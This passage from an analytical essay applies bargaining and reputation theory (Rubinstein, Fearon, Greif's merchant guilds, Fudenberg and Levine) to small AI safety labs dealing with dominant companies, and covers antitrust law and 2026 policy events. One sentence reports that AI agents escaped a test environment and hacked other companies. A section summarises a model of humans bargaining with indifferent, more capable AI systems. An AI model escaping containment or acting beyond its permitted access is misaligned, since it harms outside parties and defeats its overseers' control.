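An equal split of the gain assumes that the parties are equally good at bargaining. A weighted version of Nash's solution drops this assumption. If the stronger party has three times the lab's weight, it takes 3 of the 4 units of gain, and the payoffs become 8 and 2.

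Ariel Rubinstein (1982) showed how differences in patience could produce such an advantage. In his model, two parties take turns to propose a division, and each rejection costs them time. A party accepts an offer if it is at least as good as waiting to make its own. The first party to propose gets the share

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ is its own discount factor from one offer to the next and δ₂ is the other party's. If the stronger party proposes first with a discount factor of 0.9 and the lab's is 0.8, the stronger party gets 0.2 / 0.28, or 71 per cent of the gain. If the lab proposes first, the stronger party still gets 64 per cent. If both had a discount factor of 0.9, whoever proposed first would get only about 53 per cent. A lab that has to raise money every year is likely to be the less patient side, and this weakens it in negotiations even if its work is valuable.

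### Why a long future can delay an agreement

Patience makes agreements easier to keep but can make them harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled two states that must first agree on one of two deals and then keep it. Each state prefers a different deal and can hold out for it, but the lack of cooperation harms both until one gives way and accepts the other's preferred deal. The second phase, in which they must keep the deal, is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with grim trigger.

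If the two states don't settle at once, their expected delay is

(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

Here *x* and *y* are one state's shares of the benefit under its better and worse deals, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two states' costs of non-cooperation, and *r* is the discount rate, which is low when the future matters a lot. For example, suppose the stronger side gets 70 per cent of the benefit under one deal and 30 per cent under the other, and the costs are 0.1 for the stronger side and 0.4 for the weaker. The expected delay is about 3.6 years at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. At 5 per cent it doubles to about 7.3 years, because better terms are worth more when they will last longer, and the states lose less by waiting for them.

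A small lab may not survive a delay that long. However, the result depends on the parties having only two deals to choose from. In Rubinstein's model, where they can propose any division and know each other's preferences, they agree immediately no matter how patient they are. Fearon acknowledged that real negotiators usually have more options, but pointed out that getting officials and interest groups to support a new offer can be difficult.

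Power also affects which deals can last. Fearon called a state more powerful if it loses less from non-cooperation, which is close to what "stronger party" means here. Suppose the losses from non-cooperation are the same as before, a lone breach is worth 1.5 a year and the discount rate is 20 per cent. A deal that gives the stronger party 70 per cent can survive if each party takes up to 2.3 years to notice a breach. If the weaker party gets the 70 per cent, the limit falls to about 1.4 years. The weaker party will tolerate a worse deal than the stronger party will, because it has more to lose.

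Fearon concludes that if neither side expects an agreement to be enforceable, neither has a reason to negotiate seriously, and a party may concede everything with no intention of complying. A dominant company may fight over every clause because it expects the clauses to bind it. Quick agreement is therefore a warning sign for a lab, but a weak one, because it can also mean that the terms suit both sides.

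### How a bargain can leave the weaker party worse off

A party will normally reject a deal that gives it less than it would get if the talks failed. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that being able to refuse protects a party less than it seems to, because it can be worse off after failed talks than it was before the two parties met.

Suppose a lab earns 3 per period on its own. It then moves its systems into the stronger party's data centres and gives up its other suppliers, so it would get only 1 if the relationship ended. If the stronger party has three times the lab's bargaining weight, the lab gets 2 from a deal, and it accepts because 2 is better than 1. The deal is peaceful and voluntary, but the lab is worse off than if the two had never met, when it would have earned 3.

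Mohseni's paper models humans as the weaker party and AI systems as the stronger one. The question is when humans can stay at least as well off as they were before AI, if the AI doesn't care about them. In simplified form, the condition is

**share the weaker party needs < (1 − θ) + γ.**

The needed share is the fraction of resources that would restore the weaker party to its earlier position. Without the weaker party, the stronger one keeps a fraction θ of its productivity. If bargaining fails, the weaker party can impose a loss γ, measured as a fraction of what the stronger party could produce. If the needed share is 10 per cent and θ is 80 per cent, a suitable deal exists. If θ is 95 per cent, such a deal exists only if the weaker party can also impose a loss of more than 5 per cent.

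Even when a suitable deal exists, the weaker party may not get it. Mohseni shows that as the AI's bargaining power becomes overwhelming, humans receive only the greater of what they would get if talks failed and what the AI must give them to keep them working.

This reasoning applies quite well to two organisations. Mohseni requires only that the parties can have different preferences, that each can affect the other's payoff, and that the division depends on what happens if they stop cooperating. A lab and its investor meet all three conditions. The stronger party's size isn't directly part of the condition, so a company could grow tenfold and still have reason to keep an agreement if it depended on the lab as much as before. But a lawsuit or boycott that costs a fixed sum would matter much less to the company after it had grown.

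Other parts of the paper apply less well here. Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that AI systems become more independent as they become more capable, whereas a company might come to rely more on a specialised lab. The paper's stronger claims also concern AI systems with insatiable goals. And two companies are usually subject to a court that neither controls, which limits how badly one can treat the other after talks fail. The model better fits a lab dealing with a government that can rewrite the rules.

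### An experiment with unequal players

The pooled experiments of Dal Bó and Fréchette involved players with equal payoffs. *Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when players are unequal. In each round, both players received tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied each player's contribution by that player's productivity and split the result equally. With a productivity of 1.6, a player who contributed one token got back 0.8 and gave the partner 0.8, so the pair gained 0.6 tokens but the contributor lost 0.2.

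Hauser and colleagues recruited 436 people online and paired them at random, and 203 pairs completed the game. Each game lasted at least 20 rounds, and from round 20 on, each round had a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another. Players knew each other's tokens and productivity. The last column below gives the lowest constant chance of another round at which both players could sustain full contributions in each treatment, calculated from the paper's equilibrium condition.

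| Treatment | Tokens per round | Productivity | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Unequal tokens | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Aligned (richer player more productive) | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 |
| Misaligned (richer player less productive) | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | Impossible |

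The results broadly followed these predictions. When only the tokens were unequal, both players cooperated less than under full equality, and the richer player contributed a significantly smaller share of its tokens than the poorer one. The aligned treatment produced the largest surplus of all five, and most richer players in it gave the same share of their tokens as their partner did. In the misaligned treatment, contributions were much lower, and richer players often matched the number of tokens their partner gave rather than the share. In 12.4 per cent of rounds, both players gave 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had but a third of what the richer one had.

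Extreme inequality rules out full cooperation in the model, whatever the players' productivities. If both have a productivity of 1.6, full cooperation is impossible once one holds 80 per cent of the tokens, however likely another round is, because the poorer player contributes too little for the threat of withdrawal to deter the richer one. If the richer player's productivity is 1.9 and the poorer player's is 1.3, the limit rises to about 93 per cent. If the two productivities are reversed, it drops to about 73 per cent, just below the richer player's share in the misaligned treatment.

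Some inequality helps in the aligned case because the richer player gets back 0.95 of every token it contributes, so it needs little pressure from its partner to cooperate. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the distribution most favourable to cooperation gives the more productive player about 69 per cent of the tokens. This may be encouraging for an agreement with a dominant developer whose own caution removes most of the danger it faces. The prospects are less encouraging with a rich company that depends on a small lab for safety expertise but adds little to safety itself, which looks more like the misaligned case.

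The comparison is limited because participants earned an average bonus of $1.70, and neither player could buy the other or find a new partner. People kept contributing in the misaligned treatment, even though the theory allows no equilibrium with full contributions there. So the claim that a stronger party complies *only* while it needs the weaker one is probably too strong, at least for individuals playing for small sums.

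### Whether a lab can create and maintain need

People with more faith in shared interests can reply that the stronger party's need for the lab isn't fixed. A lab can keep producing research the stronger party wants, retain staff who would leave if the agreement ended, or link safety to other things it supplies. Mohseni similarly recommends that humans dealing with AI track how much the stronger party still depends on them, preserve their ability to penalize it, and secure commitments while they still have leverage.

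For the stronger party to keep complying, the lab has to keep renewing what it contributes. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 per period to the stronger party, whose discount factor is 0.9, and breaking it brings an immediate gain of 3. If the agreement keeps its value, the future losses from a breach add up to 9. But if the stronger party learns to replace a fifth of the remaining value each period, the losses add up to only 0.72 / 0.28, or about 2.6. It then does better by breaking the agreement at once, even though it still needs the lab today.

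Slower erosion does not save the agreement if both sides can foresee the year when a breach will become worthwhile. Neither has future cooperation to protect in the year before, so the agreement unravels as it does with a fixed end date. Uncertainty about that year may keep it going for longer. Powell (2006) analysed a related commitment problem, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

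The lab must also be able and willing to withhold what the stronger party needs. A model gives the lab no leverage, however useful it is, once the stronger party holds the weights, although future versions might. Withholding those versions also hurts the lab, which in the original example loses 3 per period when the agreement ends. If the stronger party expects the lab to run out of money and come back, it will feel little need to comply.

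Finally, the stronger party must not be able to get the same thing elsewhere. Mohseni proves that if several identical groups can supply what the stronger party depends on, each gets only its disagreement payoff, however great that dependence is. A dominant company could therefore rely completely on outside safety research and still have no reason to keep its promises to any particular lab. The suppliers could avoid this by controlling the supply jointly.

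## The view that weaker parties must act together to make a breach costly

Supporters of this view think a small lab gains security by arranging for others to respond when a stronger party breaks a promise to it. They think neither goodwill nor need protects the lab for long. They accept that a stronger party keeps its word only when a breach would hurt it, and that most labs are too small to inflict that harm alone, but they think several small parties can do so together.

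The best-known case for this view comes from medieval trade. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that merchant guilds let rulers give foreign traders a believable promise of safety. Greif restated the argument with more history in a book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* (2006).

### Why a ruler's promise to one merchant failed

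A medieval ruler wanted foreign merchants to come because he taxed their trade. He would promise them safety, but once they had arrived he could seize their goods or save money by not protecting them. Edward I of England noted in 1283 that many merchants were staying away because the country did not protect their property well. Castles gave defenders a large advantage, so the merchants' home towns could seldom send an army, and the main way to punish a ruler was to stop trading.

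A merchant who suffers abuse doesn't come back, and the ruler loses the taxes that merchant would have paid. A ruler who deals with hundreds of merchants loses little when one leaves, so this punishment isn't enough to deter abuse, even in a repeated game. Greif's model makes this precise.

Let *x* be the number of merchants who visit in a period and *f*(*x*) the value of their trade. This value rises with *x* until it peaks at *x*\*, the efficient volume of trade, where one more merchant adds nothing. The ruler collects a tax τ on each unit of value and spends *c* on protecting it. If he withholds protection from a fraction ε of the merchants, he immediately saves ε*cf*(*x*\*). If only those merchants stay away afterwards, he loses

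(τ − *c*)[*f*(*x*\*) − *f*(*x*\*(1 − ε))]

in every later period. Because the curve is flat at its peak, this loss is tiny when ε is small. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *x*(2 − *x*), cheating 1 per cent of the merchants reduces later trade by only 0.01 per cent. With a tax of twice the cost of protection and a discount factor of 0.95, the ruler saves about five times as much as he will ever lose. A more patient ruler would still gain by cheating a smaller fraction, so no discount factor below 1 keeps him honest at the efficient volume.

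Word of mouth doesn't solve the problem, because even if ten merchants leave for every one the ruler cheats, he can cheat so few that he loses almost nothing.

The result changes if a guild can call all the merchants away. Greif assumes that the chance of an embargo is at least as high as the fraction of merchants cheated. The ruler then risks his whole net revenue, and he stays honest if *c* ≤ (τ − *c*)δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to **δ ≥ *c* / τ**. If the tax is twice the cost of protection, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough.

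### How the guilds kept their own members in line

An embargo gives each merchant a reason to break it. When most traders stay away, the ruler values the remaining ones more, so he can offer them unusually good terms and has a stronger incentive to honour those terms. Greif therefore argued that a guild needed to be able to punish its own members as well as announce an embargo.

Many guilds had this power because they controlled trade at home. Members had exclusive rights in their own town, which they could lose if they ignored the guild. Flemish rules of 1240 barred anyone who defied the guild's decisions from selling, lodging or eating with the other merchants.

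Genoa, whose government did the work of a guild, embargoed the Persian city of Tabriz after its ruler confiscated Genoese goods in 1340. Three years later the merchant Tommaso Gentile fell ill on his way to China and returned through Tabriz. His father had to defend him before Genoa's board of overseas trade, which acquitted him because illness had forced him to take that route and he had carried no merchandise.

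The German towns used force as well. After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, the towns stopped exporting grain to Norway and stationed ships in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers. The resulting famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. Bremen had refused to take part, and the other towns expelled its merchants from every *Kontor*, or German trading office abroad.

### What the historical evidence shows

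The dealings between German merchants and Bruges are the most informative case. In 1280 the Germans and most other foreign traders left Bruges for nearby Aardenburg because the city kept violating their privileges. They came back two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but went on mistreating the Germans. Greif argues that this happened because the Kontor controlled only the Germans in Bruges at the time and could not stop others from taking their place.

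By 1307 the German towns could discipline their own members, as they had shown with Bremen. An embargo by the Germans alone from 1307 to 1309 was enough to make Bruges honour its agreements, and trade in Flanders flourished for about fifty years. When a new dispute led to another embargo in 1358, the Hansa, the league of German trading towns, threatened to permanently exclude any member that broke the embargo. Bruges tried to win over Cologne with special privileges, but Cologne refused, and Bruges settled in 1360.

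This is fairly good evidence because the same city treated groups differently after the same embargo. But the Italians and Spaniards were also important customers, so their better organisation may not explain the whole difference. Embargoes also have limits. The ruler of Tabriz promised compensation in 1344 and Genoa lifted the ban, but many of the traders who returned lost their goods or their lives.

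Some of the other evidence shows that merchants valued security, but not that guilds provided it. Genoa's trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before a treaty of 1161. It then rose to 1,057 lire, although the treaty cut customs duties only slightly. Greif attributes the treaty's durability to a political alliance between the two sides.

Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, argued that guilds had to be able to restrict their membership but did not need to punish members who broke an embargo. If they are right, a coalition of labs could be easier to build than Greif's account implies.

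Greif argued that a ruler gained from facing an organised group of merchants because it made his own promises believable. A dominant AI company that wants labs to trust it with their models could benefit in the same way. A different theory treats guilds as monopolies that merchants formed to get better terms. Greif replied that this does not explain why powerful rulers helped foreign merchants to organise, or why trade grew when they did. But he acknowledged that the Hansa, once secure, crushed competing groups of traders, and regulators have a similar worry about AI companies that want to coordinate.

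### The calculation with four labs

Suppose the stronger party in the running example has separate agreements with four identical labs, each with the original payoffs of 6, 9 and 5. Its threshold is still the immediate gain divided by that gain plus the loss in each later period.

| Labs cheated | Labs that retaliate | Immediate gain | Loss per later period | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
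| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |

If the stronger party cheats one lab and only that lab retaliates, the threshold is 0.75, as before. If all four labs retaliate, it falls to 3/7, or about 0.43, so a pact to retaliate together protects a lab against being singled out. The pact adds nothing if the stronger party cheats all four at once, because all four would have retaliated anyway. The threshold is then 12/16, which is again 0.75.

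With a discount factor of 0.6, the stronger party has no reason to cheat one lab, because it would gain 3 and lose 6 in later periods. But if it cheated all four labs at once, it would gain 12 and still lose only 6. The pact therefore helps only if something makes it difficult to cheat them all at once, such as contracts that come up for renewal in different years.

A pact is more useful when the labs can replace each other, as the merchants could. Suppose the first agreement is worth 1.75 per period to the stronger party, the second 1.25, the third 0.75 and the fourth 0.25. The total is still 4, but losing one lab now lowers it by only 0.25, so the threshold when a lab retaliates alone rises to 3/3.25, or about 0.92. If all four retaliate, the thresholds are still 0.43 for cheating one lab and 0.75 for cheating all of them. So for discount factors between 0.75 and 0.92, the pact sustains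 agreements that four separate threats could not.

### What breaks a coalition

Labs that can replace each other also find it harder to stay united. Suppose the stronger party has a discount factor of 0.85 and the four labs have no pact. If it cheats one of them, it gains 3 and loses only about 1.4 in later periods. It then has good reason to keep its word to the other three, because it would lose 0.75 per period, or 4.25 in total, if another lab left. Greif observed the same effect among merchants, where abusing some of them made the ruler's promises to the rest more credible.

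The three remaining labs can therefore carry on safely, whereas retaliating would lower each one's payoff by 3 per period. To make the threat believable, the coalition must offer its members a benefit worth at least that much that it can withdraw. Shared computing power or joint safety research might work, as trading rights at home did for the guilds.

A lab may also stay out because it expects enough others to retaliate. With a discount factor of 0.55, three retaliating labs deter the stronger party from cheating one lab, but two do not. Any one of four labs can therefore leave retaliation to the other three, but if two labs do this, the remaining two cannot deter cheating.

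A member that takes the excluded lab's place does even more damage, because the stronger party then loses little or nothing by cheating that lab. Members do face this temptation. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* said both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the Pentagon arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

### Antitrust law and joint action in 2026

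American antitrust law is a further obstacle. A lab can usually decide alone to stop supplying a customer, but competitors who agree to stop together may be committing an illegal boycott. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly refused new court appointments until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were also small suppliers facing a government, although their aim was money rather than safety.

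A safety motive might not be a defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected the public from dangerous work. A lab is therefore free to threaten retaliation on its own, which is a weak threat, but joining other labs in a stronger collective threat could get it sued.

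An agreement to slow development carries a similar risk even if nobody refuses to supply anyone. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight warned that under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, courts could treat it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. The firm found that existing exemptions, including the one for cooperative research, offer only partial protection.

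Companies have also lacked general guidance on how far competitors may collaborate. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and began consulting on a replacement in February 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported that the agencies were still revising the guidelines in July.

The issue became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, objected that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use them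 to keep out competitors. Some smaller technology companies shared this concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

Ferguson's remark appears in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which also explains what companies can probably do already. In 2014 the agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law if the sharing was properly designed. Sharing information about model vulnerabilities or incidents in a similar way should be fairly safe legally, but agreements on release dates or the pace of development are much riskier. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any leading lab with a concern.

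The companies disagreed about how much protection they needed. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The talks appeared to be about cooperation on safety, not a general slowdown.

Even so, a lawsuit filed that month accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Guidance from the agencies would not fully remove this risk, because it can influence courts but doesn't bind them in private cases.

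Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Congress was still negotiating that bill at the start of December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

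Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November opposed a new law creating a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

Labs can therefore copy the guilds' exchange of information more easily than their embargoes. A lab that warns others about a dangerous failure in a partner's systems has a reasonable legal defence. If the labs then agree to cut that partner off, their legal position is much weaker, and the exemption Banks and Schiff proposed would not obviously help them.

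### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees can also form a coalition across companies. On 28 July 2026, staff of leading AI developers published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures that day, including some from staff at smaller labs such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 in early August.

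Most of the attention went to the large companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that senior executives had also signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The employees asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary but did not demand an immediate slowdown. Asking the government also carried less legal risk than a pact between companies, because US antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together.

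OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026). In September Amodei published his own plan for slowing down. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to employees', and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

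The government did not do what the employees had asked. President Trump opposed a slowdown, and his administration reached a voluntary accord with six companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures cover how each company monitors its models and do not limit the pace of development.

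It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed to any of this. A week before it appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident had shaken even Altman. An Anthropic researcher's resignation and public warning in September added to the pressure. Some of the executives who later supported slowing down had signed the letter, so it did not have to persuade them.

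The letter also differed from a guild embargo because the employees did not say what they would do if companies or governments ignored them. They had some leverage, since a developer would struggle to replace many senior researchers at once. A joint promise to stop work would have used that leverage, but each employee would then have faced the same temptation as a merchant during an embargo, because a rival lab would probably have paid very well for anyone willing to keep working.

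## Whether breaking a promise to a small lab damages a dominant actor's reputation

A dominant company that cheats one small lab may lose little from that lab's response, but it also has other partners, customers and staff. If they start to expect the same treatment, the breach harms the company more than the running example allows for. This loss of trust takes less organisation than a guild embargo, because each observer only has to revise its own opinion of the company.

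### How a reputation forms

Game theorists treat a reputation as a belief about what type of player someone is. Most companies may keep a promise only when doing so benefits them, but a partner can suspect that a particular company always keeps its word. Each promise the company keeps makes that more likely, and a single breach rules it out. A self-interested company can therefore gain by keeping promises it would otherwise break.

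Suppose a company meets a series of small labs, each of which deals with the company only once but knows how it has behaved so far. In each period the lab decides whether to sign an agreement, and the company decides at the same time whether to observe the safety limits. The company's payoffs come from the running example. If the lab signs, the company gets 6 for keeping the agreement and 9 for breaking it. If the lab refuses, the company gets 3 for observing the limits and 5 for ignoring them. The lab gets 4 from a kept agreement, 0 from a broken one and 1 if it refuses. It therefore signs if it thinks the company is at least 25 per cent likely to observe the limits.

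Suppose a lab refuses to sign when it puts the overall chance of good conduct below 25 per cent. The first lab sees a 5 per cent chance that the company is the honest type, and it refuses. If the company observes the limits anyway, the next lab's estimate that the company is honest is, by Bayes' rule, 5 per cent divided by the first lab's estimate of the chance of good conduct, which comes to more than 20 per cent. If the second lab also refuses and the company again observes the limits, the estimate rises above 80 per cent and the third lab signs. A company that always observes the limits will therefore face at most two refusals.

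Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved the general result. If partners see any chance, however small, that a long-lived player always follows the strategy it would most like to commit to, a sufficiently patient player gets almost as much as if it really could commit. The reason is that partners can be surprised only a limited number of times. If μ is the initial chance of the honest type and π is the lowest probability of good conduct at which a partner cooperates, there are at most ln μ / ln π refusals. In the example, the company's average payoff per period is at least

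3(1 − δ²) + 6δ².

The guarantee is worth 5.43 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 5.94 with 0.99, compared with 5 if no lab ever signs. With a discount factor below about 0.82, it is worth less than 5, so an impatient company may not bother to build a reputation.

Fudenberg and Levine's bound holds whatever types the partners consider possible, as long as the honest type is one of them. It is compatible with Fudenberg and Maskin's finding that slight suspicions of irrationality can support almost any outcome, because Fudenberg and Maskin chose a particular suspicion to fit each outcome, and both of their players were long-lived.

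The bound protects the company's payoff, though, and the labs may get very little. Fudenberg and Levine later extended the argument to players who want to commit to behaving well only some of the time. If labs believe that a company keeps 30 per cent of its agreements, each expects 1.2 from signing and still signs. The company then averages 8.1, compared with 6 if it always kept its word, so a dominant actor profits most from a reputation just good enough to attract the next partner.

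### Why a reputation for toughness can be easier to build

In the example, labs could see whether the company observed the limits even when they refused to sign, but often labs can't see this. If a lab never hands over its model, neither it nor later labs find out whether the company would have respected the conditions. Fudenberg and Levine noted that their result needs modifying when observers cannot tell two strategies apart. Labs may then keep refusing to deal with an honest company and so never learn that it is honest. The company could start with small agreements that risk little, but a lab would still have to be willing to sign the first one.

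A company that wants to look tough doesn't have this problem. Suppose it demands that each lab drop its safety conditions. If the lab gives in, the company gets 8 and the lab gets 1. If the lab holds out, the company can concede, which gives it 6 and the lab 4, or cut the lab off, which gives it 4 and the lab 0. A lab gives in once it thinks the company is at least 75 per cent likely to cut it off. If labs initially see a 5 per cent chance that the company never concedes, at most ten will hold out against a company that cuts off every lab that does. Even if the first ten labs all hold out, a company with a discount factor above about 0.93 does better by cutting them off than by always conceding. The company gets what it wants whenever a lab gives in, even though nobody learns whether it would have carried out its threat.

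Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, extended this reasoning to two long-lived parties, such as a lab and its parent company. He showed that a party can still benefit from building a reputation if the strategy it would most like to commit to holds the other party down to its reservation value, the least that party can be forced to accept. The party building the reputation must also be sufficiently patient relative to the other. If both try to look tough, the advantage goes to the one that is sufficiently more patient, or that the other thinks is more likely to be stubborn. Impatience therefore puts a lab at a disadvantage, as it does in Rubinstein's bargaining model.

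The guarantee does not hold outside such conflicts. In the 1992 working-paper version, Schmidt constructed a game in which both sides want to cooperate, but the partner holds back in every twentieth period because it fears provoking a third, unpredictable type of player. The patient party then averages 9.5 instead of 10, however patient it is. That loss is small, but it can be larger in other examples. In our running example, a prisoner's dilemma, the theorem guarantees the stronger party only its no-agreement payoff of 5, because the action it would most like to commit to in every period is breaking the agreement. Schmidt observed that the difficulty in a prisoner's dilemma is committing to cooperate.

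Equal patience does not remove this difference. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, studied games in which one party's favourite commitment gives it its best possible payoff and leaves the other with its reservation value. They proved that a reputation for toughness works in these games even between equally patient parties, provided that only one side's type is in doubt and other unusual types are unlikely. If both sides might be stubborn, they expected a war of attrition. Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas had earlier shown that reputation can fail in a game where both players want the same outcome, because a patient partner may wait so long before responding to good conduct that building the reputation is no longer worthwhile.

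Concern for its reputation may give a dominant actor a reason to break a promise to a small lab, if it wants others to see it as unyielding. The Athenians reasoned this way when they refused to let Melos stay neutral.

### What the audience has to see and agree on

A breach harms the stronger party beyond its relationship with the lab only if other people see it, agree that it was a breach, and have dealings with the stronger party that it values. The harm is smaller if any of these conditions is only partly met.

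Suppose the stronger party in the running example has other dealings worth 10 per period, and partners who think it has cheated cut those dealings by a fifth. If every partner sees the breach and agrees that it is one, the stronger party loses 2 per period on top of the 1 it loses from the lab, and its threshold falls from 0.75 to 3/6, or 0.50. If partners have only a 50 per cent chance of noticing, and those who notice have a 40 per cent chance of calling it a breach, the expected extra loss is 0.4 per period and the threshold is 3/4.4, or about 0.68. A stronger party with a discount factor of 0.6 would keep the agreement in the first case and break it in the second.

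Agreement can be the hardest of these conditions to meet. In *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck argued that lenders to governments distinguish an excusable default, caused by circumstances that both sides implicitly allowed for, from an unjustifiable refusal to pay, and that only the refusal ruins a government's reputation. The distinction is sensible because the parties to an agreement can't foresee everything. But it also gives a stronger party a reason to describe every breach as a response to changed circumstances, which is hard to disprove if the safety agreement is vague.

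### Whether losing future partners deters a breach

Debts between states are a good test of reputation because lenders can seldom seize a government's property. A common explanation for why governments repay is that a defaulter would lose access to future loans. Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argued in *Sovereign Debt* that this threat alone can't support lending to small countries, and that lenders need direct sanctions, such as the ability to disrupt a country's trade.

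In a simplified model by Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe, published in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review* (1997), a government has a project that costs 1 every second year and yields, for example, 1.50 the year after. It borrows the 1 at 10 per cent interest, repays 1.10 and keeps 0.40. If it instead defaults when the 1.10 falls due and never borrows again, it can deposit 0.91 abroad, which grows to 1 in a year and pays for the next project, and spend the other 0.59. It can do the same in every later cycle. It is 0.19 better off each time, no matter how patient it is, so exclusion from borrowing doesn't deter it from defaulting.

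A dominant AI company could be in a similar position. If a breach gives it a lab's research or enough profit to build its own safety team, it may no longer need partners who trust it. It can pay the next supplier in advance, and a supplier that has already been paid has little reason to care how the company treated others. The comparison fails for labs that want limits on how the company uses their work, because the company can't deliver years of restraint in advance. A company with a bad record might therefore lose the labs that care most about safety and keep those that mainly want money.

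The argument also assumes that lenders compete with one another. Bulow and Rogoff acknowledged that if a country benefits from dealing with a particular lender, the cost of replacing that lender can give the country a reason to repay some debt. They thought this cost was probably small for most countries. It may be larger for a company that relies on rare expertise.

The main reply is that a default can damage relationships that have nothing to do with debt. Cole and Kehoe accepted that reputation as a borrower isn't enough by itself to support lending, but rejected the conclusion that lenders need direct sanctions. Their example is an oil company that withdraws from negotiations over a drilling lease after the government defaults on its foreign loans. In their model, this spillover can support large debts if the other relationship brings lasting benefits and the government is patient enough.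 A relationship whose benefits run out doesn't help, because the government will eventually have nothing left to protect.

Cole and Kehoe used a repeated relationship with workers as their example of lasting benefits. AI companies also need to keep hiring, so their employees could protect a small lab even when its commercial rivals would not. But the model shows only that workers' reactions can sustain repayment if everyone expects them, not that workers will react to a broken promise made to someone else.

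### What companies disclosed about their 2023 promises

Outsiders first need to know whether a company has kept its word. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting systems' limitations. They carried no penalties and created no way to monitor compliance.

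*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

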